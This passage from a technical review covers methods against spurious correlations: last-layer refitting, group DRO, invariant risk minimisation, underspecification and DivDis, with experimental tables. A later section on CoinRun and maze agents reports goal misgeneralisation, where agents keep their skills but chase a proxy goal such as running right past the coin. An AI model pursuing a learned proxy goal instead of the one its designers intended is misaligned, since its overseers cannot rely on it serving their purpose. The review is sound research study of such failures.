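| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fell because they weight the groups by their shares of the training set, where the proxy is usually right. The method also worked when the network's original training data had no cases where the proxy and the truth disagreed. In that setting, the refit raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 31.9% to 89.9%, though ImageNet features alone would have done nearly as well. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.4% to 66.5%, again with a pretrained network.

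Refitting on the original training examples works less well, giving 80.7% on CelebA instead of 88.3%. The network has already fitted those examples, so its activations for the ones from rare groups differ from its activations for new examples from the same groups.

The last layer seems to account for most of the variation between training runs. Across eight training settings on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before the refit, but only from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. Izmailov and colleagues also tried a method that minimises the error on the worst group, which scored 90.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After a refit, the two were about equal, at 90.0% and 91.1%. The method had given the bird features more weight without making them noticeably better.

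On chest X-rays, however, the refit often failed to improve the detection of collapsed lungs in the worst group. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the networks had already weighted their features correctly. The networks may instead never have learned good features for lungs without a drain, in which case no new weighting could help.

### Does the refit remove the proxy?

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training set had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. They pasted patches onto pictures of malignant lesions to create the missing group for the refit and the test.

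| Group | Ordinary training | After refit |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Average | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Results on the original worst group improved by 21 points, but results on benign lesions without a patch fell by 17. Patches probably had little to do with either change. The original network did not do much worse on malignant lesions with pasted patches, as it should have if it had treated the patches as a sign of a benign lesion. Its errors on malignant lesions probably arose mostly because these lesions made up only 12% of the training set. Refitting on equal numbers of both classes makes a network more likely to answer "malignant", which would improve results on malignant lesions and worsen them on benign ones even if the network ignored patches.

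Le and colleagues also examined individual units in the network. Some responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch, and the refit could keep the lesion units and drop the patch units. Other units responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when there was one, and the refit kept some of these. A new last layer can change the weight of such a unit but can't separate the two signals inside it. The evidence is a few example maps, which the researchers acknowledge may be inaccurate.

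Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured the remaining influence of the proxy more directly, using digits paired with CIFAR photographs. They replaced the photograph in each image with another one and recorded how much the output changed ($E_{\text{truth}}$), then did the same with the digit ($E_{\text{proxy}}$). The truth's share of the influence is the average of

$$\frac{E_{\text{truth}}}{E_{\text{truth}}+E_{\text{proxy}}}$$

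The share was 69.9% after ordinary training, 81.6% after the refit, and 95.6% for a network trained without the correlation, so the refit closed a little less than half of the gap. This is evidence that the method leaves some of the proxy in place, and it is much better evidence than the maps.

The mixing seems to happen late in the network. Individual locations in the last convolutional layer mostly responded to either the digit or the photograph, but the next step averages each unit's response across the image. When Chew and Wang replaced that average with a trainable weighting of locations, and fitted the weighting and the last layer together on the balanced data, the truth's share rose to 95.2%. Accuracy on divergent cases improved less, from 75.6% with the ordinary refit to 79.0%, so many of the remaining errors probably come from poor recognition of the photographs. The new weighting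 gave no clear advantage for coloured digits, where proxy and truth occupy the same pixels.

### The need for labelled divergent cases

LaBonte and colleagues reported that refitting the last layer could help even without better data. They refitted it on a held-out part of the training set, balancing the classes but not the groups, and improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) traced most of this gain to other causes. On CelebA and CivilComments, the class-balancing method had weakened the original networks, which left more room for improvement. On Waterbirds, the refit had used validation data, where divergent cases are much more common than in the training set.

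Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the refit, keeping the amount of data constant. The refit generally improved on ordinary training only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. When both were equally unbalanced, the refit brought no significant gain.

The earlier two-feature example shows why. Suppose the frozen activations are the truth, ±1, and the proxy, ±3. Deep feature reweighting penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, so if the refit data contain no divergent case, the new layer gets the weights (0, ⅓) and uses only the proxy. As before, adding a single divergent case with its true label changes the weights to (1, 0).

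Chew and Wang also fitted their modified final layers to predict the digit instead of the photograph, using the same frozen network. The photograph's share of the influence then fell to 6.1%. The network's activations could be used to predict either the digit or the photograph, and the labels used in the refit determined which one the model predicted.

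## How far do correctly labelled counterexamples go?

A single counterexample fixed the two-feature classifier, but large networks can memorise exceptions and usually need more. The most informative measurements come from language models tested on HANS, where every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained five models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, where guessing scores 50%. For a second task, they trained the models on pairs of questions from the website Quora to decide whether both questions mean the same thing, then tested them on PAWS, which consists of pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings.

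| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining clearly helped on HANS, but Tu and colleagues found that pretrained models still needed training examples showing that word overlap can fail. MultiNLI has about 393,000 training pairs, and in 727 of them the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261 such pairs, presumably because they matched words differently.) Tu and colleagues removed increasing numbers of non-entailment pairs, starting with those that had the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell for every model, and most of the pretrained ones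 ended up near chance. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not lower accuracy.

Most models reached that point when 6.4% of the data had been removed. The paper does not specify the total, but it seems to be the whole training set, so 6.4% would be about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with complete overlap. The models were therefore also learning from pairs in which most of the words matched, and the experiment does not show that the 727 examples alone were enough.

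The models also took longer to learn the counterexamples. Accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. BERT-base had scored only 53.8% on HANS in an earlier test with shorter training. A developer who stops training when ordinary accuracy stops improving will therefore stop before the model has finished learning the counterexamples.

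### Why PAWS improved so little

None of the pretrained models did much better on PAWS than the one without pretraining, and some did worse. The Quora data have fewer counterexamples. Of 364,000 pairs, 247 contain exactly the same words but differ in meaning. These counterexamples are also harder to learn from. HANS comes from a few templates, whereas PAWS contains real questions in which two words may have swapped places, such as "smart" and "dumb" in a question about dogs. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS.

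To separate the difficulty of the examples from their quantity, Tu and colleagues trained models directly on 11,990 examples from each test. All the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS. They improved slowly on PAWS and had difficulty reaching 90% even with all the examples, so it is not surprising that 247 were too few.

Training on related tasks at the same time raised BERT-base from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS. Removing 228 counterexamples from the Quora data lowered the score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. This is cleaner evidence than the HANS experiment, because such a small set, 0.06% of the Quora data, accounted for most of the improvement. The extra tasks apparently helped the model learn from counterexamples it already had, and helped much less without them.

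### Giving rare groups more weight

If every training image has a group label, two simple methods can make the rare groups count for more. *Subsampling* discards images until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. *Reweighting* keeps every image but weights each one by the inverse of its group's share of the data, so a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land.

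Upweighting the counterexamples and subsampling the majority can have quite different effects on a large network. Once the network has memorised the counterexamples, its loss on them is close to zero, so multiplying that loss by 62 makes little difference. Subsampling removes most of the majority examples that made the proxy useful, but this means discarding most of the data.

Cruder versions balance only the classes, so they need no group labels. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) notes that even class balancing alone can help. In CelebA, balancing the classes would raise the share of blond men from 0.9% to about 2.9%.

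*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. Sagawa and colleagues define its aim as making the loss on the worst group as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group *g*. The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, starting with equal weights, and repeats these steps:

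1. Draw a training example and compute its loss ℓ. Multiply its group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
2. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to $q_g$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g\, \nabla \ell$$

Suppose one group has a loss of 2 and another a loss of 0.1, with $\eta_q = 0.01$. After 100 examples from each, the first group's weight is about 6.7 times the second's ($e^{1.9}$). As the model improves on the first group, that group's weight grows more slowly, and another group's may overtake it. Reweighting fixes its weights in advance, so they can't adjust when some groups turn out to be harder than others.

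The table gives worst-group accuracy on new data. For MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues use the presence of a negation such as "never" in the hypothesis as the proxy, rather than word overlap.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained until it fits the data | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, trained until it fits the data | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
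| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| Reweighting, best settings | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO, best settings | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

Group DRO helped little on CelebA and MultiNLI when the networks fitted nearly every training example, because even the worst group had almost no training loss to reduce. The method needs a way to prevent memorisation, such as early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights. Early stopping made ordinary training worse on the image datasets, which fits Tu and colleagues' finding that ordinary training learns the counterexamples last.

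Small groups are still easier to memorise than large ones. With a strong weight penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size. The term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

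### Finding the counterexamples without group labels

Labelling the group of every training example takes a lot of work, and is impossible if nobody knows what the proxy is. *Just Train Twice* (2021) uses a model's mistakes instead. It trains a first model in the ordinary way, but with enough regularisation that the model doesn't fit every example. It then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. If the first model used only the background, its mistakes on Waterbirds would be exactly the 240 counterexamples. In practice they also include birds that are hard to recognise and images with wrong labels.

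LaBonte and colleagues propose a method that needs even less labelling. It compares a fully trained network with a copy saved earlier in training, and requires labels only for held-out examples where their predictions differ. Counterexamples are unusually common among these examples. Fine-tuning the last layer on them can work with as few as 20 new labels. The table uses worst-group accuracies that LaBonte and colleagues compiled, partly from other papers.

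| Method | Group labels needed for training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with balanced classes | None | 81.9% | 67.2% | 69.2% |
| Just Train Twice | None | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% |
| Fine-tuning on disagreements | None | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | A held-out set | 91.1% | 89.4% | 72.6% |
| Group DRO | All training examples | 90.7% | 90.6% | 73.5% |

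The "None" entries are somewhat misleading because all of these methods except the first use group labels on a validation set to choose settings such as how long to train. In Waterbirds, 599 of the 1,199 validation images are divergent cases, more than twice as many as in the training set. Choosing the settings that do best on the worst validation group helps these methods considerably.

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, tested methods without validation group labels, choosing settings by accuracy on the worst class instead of the worst group. Just Train Twice then had a worst-group accuracy of 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA, compared with published figures of 86.7% and 81.1%. Ordinary training did better on CelebA, at 57.6%. Fine-tuning on disagreements fell to 77.4% and 43.6% on the two datasets. LaBonte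 and colleagues had found that their method still worked with 1% of the usual validation group labels, so a few labels may make a large difference.

Different implementations could explain part of these gaps, but Gourabathina and colleagues themselves ran Just Train Twice with and without group labels for tuning on GRACE, a registry of heart patients in which some age and sex groups are rare. Worst-group accuracy was 90.2% with the labels and 67.2% without them, while ordinary training scored 93.3%. Their own method did much better without group labels, scoring 90.1% on Waterbirds and 82.8% on CelebA. The method gives more weight to examples on which the model assigns a low probability to the true label, and restricts the correction to a few directions in the network's activations. These results come from the method's inventors, but they suggest that tuning does not always require group labels.

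### Invariant risk minimisation

In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation*, which looks for features that have the same relation to the label in every *environment*, such as different hospitals or photographers. Someone has to divide the training data into environments in which the proxy predicts the label to different degrees, but nobody has to identify the proxy.

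Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of one photographer's pictures and 80% of another's, with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds. If a proxy takes the values +1 and −1 and is right with probability *p*, the weight that minimises log loss is

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The best weight for the proxy is 2.9 for the first photographer and 1.4 for the second, so no single weight is best for both. If the network recognises the bird itself with 90% accuracy in both collections, the best weight for that feature is 2.2 in both.

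The training objective penalises features that would need different classifiers in different environments. In the form used by Lin and colleagues in *ZIN* (2022), it is essentially

$$R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k}\Big[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-\min_{\omega_k}R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big]$$

Φ stands for the features, ω for the shared classifier and $R_k$ for the loss in environment *k*. Each bracket measures how much the loss in environment *k* would fall if it had its own classifier $\omega_k$. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

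This depends heavily on having the right environments. If the background matched the bird in 95% of every photographer's pictures, it would look as stable as the bird, and the penalty would not discourage the model from using it. Changes in the reliability of several proxies can also cancel out. Suppose the background is right 95% of the time for the first photographer and 80% for the second, and the lighting is right 80% and 95% of the time. A model that weights the two equally would have the same relation to the label in both collections, so it would avoid the penalty. It could still fail on a third photographer's pictures if neither proxy worked there. As with group DRO, large networks add another difficulty, because if a network fits every training example, all the losses are close to zero and so is the penalty, whichever features the network uses.

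Lin and colleagues proved that, in general, an algorithm cannot discover the environments without further assumptions or additional information. For example, suppose 1,000 examples have two features, each of which matches the label 800 times, independently of the other. One way to divide the examples in half leaves the first feature matching the label 80% of the time in both halves, while the second matches it 90% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. Another division swaps the two features' results. The examples are the same in both cases, so an algorithm cannot tell from them alone which feature is stable.

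*ZIN* gets around this with auxiliary information about each example, such as the date or place of recording. It learns to use that information to divide the data so that the penalty is as large as possible, then learns features that keep the penalty small. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this method to find the stable features. Someone still has to supply information related to changes in the proxy.

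Experimental results are mixed. Delzer and Bender cite several independent comparisons in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat specialised methods. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who both helped invent invariant risk minimisation, ran one of these comparisons. Gourabathina and colleagues had better results when they supplied group labels. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, their method raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to about 71% with labels for only race or only gender, about the same as group DRO. On GRACE, with no group labels, it scored 89.9%, slightly below ordinary training.

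### A test with eight counterexamples per group

Most of these results come from datasets with at least dozens of counterexamples in each rare group. Delzer and Bender tested a harder case in their reproducibility study of April 2026. They used five sets of images:

- **Squares:** artificial images in which the truth is the brightness of a small square and the proxy is the brightness of the background.
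- **CelebA Smiling:** faces with an added watermark, whose opacity is the proxy for smiling.
- **CelebA Blond:** the usual hair-colour task, with gender as the proxy.
- **Camelyon17:** tissue images in which the truth is the presence of breast cancer and the proxy is the colour cast from one of two hospitals.
- **Follicles:** microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the truth is the stage of development and the proxy is size.

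Each of the first four datasets had two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In one version, the proxy was wrong for 2% of the images in each class, which created two rare groups. In the second, it was wrong for 2% of one class and uninformative within the other class, which created one rare group. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles kept its natural proportions, with at least 93 training images per group.

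The researchers trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on each dataset, then tried five ways of correcting it, including deep feature reweighting, group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. The last two estimate the direction in the network's activations that encodes the proxy. P-ClArC removes that direction, while RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty for responding to it. The researchers also described Just Train Twice and invariant risk minimisation but did not test them.

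The fifth, *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, manufactures new counterexamples. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*:

1. For each image, use a generative model to make a small, realistic edit that changes the classifier's answer.
2. Ask a teacher whether the true class has changed. If someone in the edited picture is now smiling, it has. If only the watermark is darker, it has not.
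3. Add the edited images in which the true class has not changed to the training set, with their original labels, and train the classifier again.

The table gives worst-group accuracy when the first four methods had correct group labels. The bottom row is the plain average of the nine results above it.

| Dataset | Before | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual distillation |
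|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Squares, one rare group | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 63.0% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Smiling, two rare groups | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Smiling, one rare group | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 14.3% | 65.4% | 84.4% |
| Blond, two rare groups | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
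| Blond, one rare group | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 55.8% | 66.1% | 67.9% |
| Camelyon17, two rare groups | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Camelyon17, one rare group | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| Ovarian follicles, natural proportions | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Average | 22.3% | 35.8% | 48.4% | 47.9% | 60.5% | 63.4% |

Delzer and Bender's main measure was mean accuracy over the four groups. By that measure, counterfactual distillation was best on six of the nine datasets, with an average of 84.1%, ahead of RR-ClArC at 78.9% and group DRO at 71.3%. Its lead in worst-group accuracy was much smaller. On the second version of Camelyon17, it lowered worst-group accuracy, and the researchers could not determine why.

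The comparison was not neutral, because Bender helped devise counterfactual distillation in 2023 and both researchers worked on the 2025 paper that extended it. A person could act as the method's teacher, but for thousands of images the researchers used a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. This gave the method an important advantage, since the other methods had group labels but no access to such a network.

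Delzer and Bender acknowledge that deep feature reweighting and group DRO were also at a disadvantage. Deep feature reweighting normally uses held-out examples, but here it had to reuse training examples, most of which the network already classified perfectly. Group DRO normally trains a model from scratch, but here it started from one that had usually memorised the counterexamples. The study is therefore good evidence that these two methods struggle under these conditions, but weaker evidence that counterfactual distillation is the best method overall.

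Correct group labels would be hard to get. Delzer and Bender tried to recover them by clustering maps of the pixels that the classifier relied on, the technique that had exposed the padding around aeroplanes. They got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets and none for CelebA Blond. In one of those five, only 20% of the images assigned to a rare group belonged there.

### Choosing settings with two validation examples

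With two validation images in a rare group, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If a model guesses on two such groups, it has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four images right. A developer who tries 100 settings that all produce models like this should expect about six to look perfect on the rare groups. Measuring a group's accuracy to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 examples.

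Delzer and Bender found several cases where this led to a bad choice. P-ClArC removes the proxy at a layer the user must choose. On one version of CelebA Blond, the first layer did best on the validation images, but the sixth did best on the test images. On Follicles, where the validation set was less extreme, the chosen setting gave a mean group accuracy of 76.6%, while another way of estimating the proxy's direction would have given 81.1%.

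The problem was worse with group labels from clustering. On one version of CelebA Smiling, RR-ClArC's mean group accuracy fell from 68.7% with correct labels to 57.0% with labels from clustering. One of the 20 settings with the best validation scores would have done about as well as before. The correction still worked, and the error was in choosing the setting. On Follicles, choosing by validation score was hardly better than choosing at random.

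Group DRO was affected less, probably because it has fewer settings to choose. Counterfactual distillation avoids group labels by measuring how often the teacher's labels confirm that an edit has changed the true class. This rate should rise as the classifier comes to rely on the truth. The measure is reliable only if the teacher is, and in this study the teacher was trained on unbiased data.

### What a handful of counterexamples can and cannot buy

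A few counterexamples help most when the network already has good features for the truth. Group DRO reached 91% on Waterbirds with a network that had already learned to recognise birds from ImageNet. Delzer and Bender's networks started from random weights, so the eight examples per rare group also had to help them learn features. Deep feature reweighting gained 23 points on Follicles, with 93 examples per group, and an average of about 12 points on the other datasets. The number of examples may not be the only reason for the larger gain, because the network had also not fully fitted the Follicles examples.

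Counterexamples to one form of a proxy may also do little to reduce a model's reliance on its other forms. About 85% of the 727 pairs that Tu and colleagues found in MultiNLI contradict the general word-overlap rule but not the two narrower rules that HANS also tests. BERT-base scored 75.8% on the templates for the general rule, 59.1% on those for complete grammatical units and 52.7% on those for unbroken runs of words. Training on related tasks raised the first score to 89.5% but raised the other two by less than three points. The lack of counterexamples to the narrower rules is the more likely reason for the uneven gains, though the templates for those rules may also be harder.

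A proxy that nobody has listed is even harder to deal with. Group DRO reduces the loss on the groups it is given, and Gourabathina and colleagues proved that leaving a group out can make the model worse on it than ordinary training would. But when they applied group DRO to the toxic comments in CivilComments with labels for a single identity, such as Black or Muslim, worst-group accuracy across all the identities was 63% to 67%, compared with 48% for ordinary training. The identities probably act as proxies in much the same way, so counterexamples for one help with the others. There is less reason to expect this for unrelated proxies, such as a chest drain and a hospital's metal token.

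## What can be done when no training example separates proxy from truth?

If the 240 counterexamples are removed from the Waterbirds training set, a model can label every remaining image correctly by using either the bird or the background. Methods that give rare groups more weight then have no rare groups to upweight, and invariant risk minimisation fails because the background predicts the label perfectly in every environment. Since both rules fit the data equally well, the learning algorithm's inductive biases determine which one the model uses, as the bias towards small weights did in the two-feature example. Identifying the right rule requires information from outside the labelled training data.

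### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. They distinguish this from cases where the proxy carries information that the rest of the input lacks. For example, a doctor's ink mark beside a mole may reflect something the doctor knew that the photograph does not show. A model that ignored the mark would then score lower on held-out data. In an underspecified problem, a model that used only the truth would score just as well as one that used the proxy, so a developer could not use the score to choose between them.

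Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an epidemic, nearly everyone is still susceptible, so the number of infected people *I* grows at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and *D* is the number of days for which they can do so. The early case counts reveal only the difference β − 1/*D*. It is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and *D* = 10, and also if β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Yet under the standard equations, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with about 4.5%. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, the value of *D* from which the fitting procedure started determined which forecast came out.

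Neural networks have a similar problem. The team trained 50 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which sets things like the initial weights. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points.

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. All matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other occupations. The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Someone choosing a model by its ordinary score could therefore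 pick one that relied heavily on gender or one that relied on it much less.

Training several copies of a model and comparing them is a useful check, but it can miss a proxy that every copy relies on. Shah and colleagues trained networks on images of digits stacked above vehicles, and all of the networks used the digit. Agreement between copies is therefore poor evidence that they have learned the truth.

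### CoinRun

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding the results of its actions, can leave the agent's goal underspecified in the same way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end, so going to the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

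The agent was still competent, since it dodged the obstacles. This kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent trained on 100,000 levels and then got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels where the coin was placed at random. A program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.5%, so the agent probably got most of its coins because they happened to be in its way.

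Two parts of Langosco and colleagues' agent learned different proxies from the same training levels instead of the coin. One part chose actions, and the other estimated how much reward lay ahead. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which fits the proxy "go right". But the estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The researchers compare this to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour and often finds several goals that explain it equally well.

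In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was a mistake only if its designers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the agent could not have learned from the training mazes which they wanted.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices systematically by training 108 agents to reach objects with a particular shape and colour. Some were trained on one object and others on two in succession. The researchers then offered the agents 276 different pairs of objects and found their choices fairly consistent. They used some of each agent's choices to fit a single score to each object, and for 89.7% of the other pairs, the scores correctly predicted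 which object the agent would choose more often.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem. The particular shapes and colours probably explain the difference, since Brown and Young found that crosses had an especially strong effect and black an especially weak one. So the algorithm's preferences follow patterns, but shape does not reliably outweigh colour.

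Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent learned to value the second object's new feature much less than it otherwise would have. This suggests that once an agent relies on a proxy, it will learn little about the truth from more training in which the proxy still works.

### Supplying the missing cases

The most direct remedy is to add cases that separate the two goals. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and randomising more levels helped further. The coin may not need to appear everywhere during training, since *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level also went for coins elsewhere.

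The threshold can be higher or lower than 2%. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built three maze games in which a mouse seeks cheese or opens chests (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025). In two of them, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated it from the right one. In the third, about 1% was enough.

They also proved that training can fail when only a small share of levels separates the goals. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the levels separates the goals. An agent that always pursues the proxy then falls at most α short of the best possible average reward. If training stops once the agent is within ε of that best average, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with an agent that ignores the true goal.

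Their remedy is to choose training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best achievable result and the agent's own:

$$\text{regret}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)$$

Here π is the agent's way of acting, θ the level and *V* the expected reward. For a mouse that always runs to the corner, regret is low when the cheese is there and high when it isn't. Choosing the levels with the highest regret therefore gives the agent more levels that separate the proxy from the true goal, and nobody has to identify the proxy. In the game with cheese in the corner, every version of this method worked when 1% of the levels separated the two goals. The best version worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, the smallest being one level in 100,000.

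That version had an unrealistic advantage because it used the true maximum reward for each level. A version that estimated the maximum from the best result so far did worse than ordinary training in the game with chests. The agent rarely did well by chance in the levels that mattered, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

If no level separates the goals, replaying old levels can't help. The method then works only if it can edit a level into one that does, and if the reward in the new level is correct. The extra information it needs is a way to produce the missing cases and the true reward for them, both of which a maze designer has. A hospital whose positive X-rays all came from one machine would need new X-rays that separate the machine from the disease, with correct diagnoses.

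### Diversify and Disambiguate

Unlabelled data are usually much easier to collect than labelled data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses them to find several rules that fit the training labels, then uses a few new labels to choose between those rules. The method, called DivDis, has four steps.

1. Build a network with a shared body and two or more output *heads*, each of which gives its own answer. Train every head to match the training labels.
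2. At the same time, run the network on unlabelled examples that include cases where proxy and truth disagree. Penalise the heads if their answers on these examples are statistically dependent.
3. Add a penalty if a head's overall mix of answers strays too far from the expected mix. This discourages a head from giving every unlabelled example the same answer.
4. Find the unlabelled examples on which the heads differ most, have a person label a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

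The penalty in step 2 is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers:

$$I(f_1;f_2)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of unlabelled examples on which the first head answers *a* and the second answers *b*. Suppose these examples contain equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, with half of each on water. If one head uses the bird and the other the background, each of the four combinations of answers has a share of 25%, and the mutual information is zero. If both heads use the background, it is ln 2, or about 0.69.

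Rewarding disagreement would work less well. A head could disagree with a background head on every unlabelled image by giving the opposite answer, but it would still be using the background. The mutual information between the two heads would also be 0.69, so the penalty discourages this.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis, with two heads and 16 new labels, on versions of standard datasets from which they had removed every counterexample. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The CelebA tasks are to predict whether a person's mouth is open, with lipstick as the proxy, and whether a person was labelled attractive, with smiling as the proxy.

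| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA, open mouth | CelebA, attractive | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary training | 7.0% | 57.0% | 41.1% | 22.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 26.5% | 51.2% | 59.8% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 59.3% | 61.3% | 39.8% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 85.6% | 68.5% | 71.5% |

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the middle three methods were bound to perform poorly, because they need counterexamples and had no access to the unlabelled data. The 7.0% for ordinary training on Waterbirds also looks unusually low. Kirichenko and colleagues measured 38.4% without counterexamples, and two ordinary networks in Lee and colleagues' comparison of ensembles reached 34.8%. Using new labels to choose between two ordinary networks gave only 36.0%, so most of DivDis's advantage came from making the heads differ.

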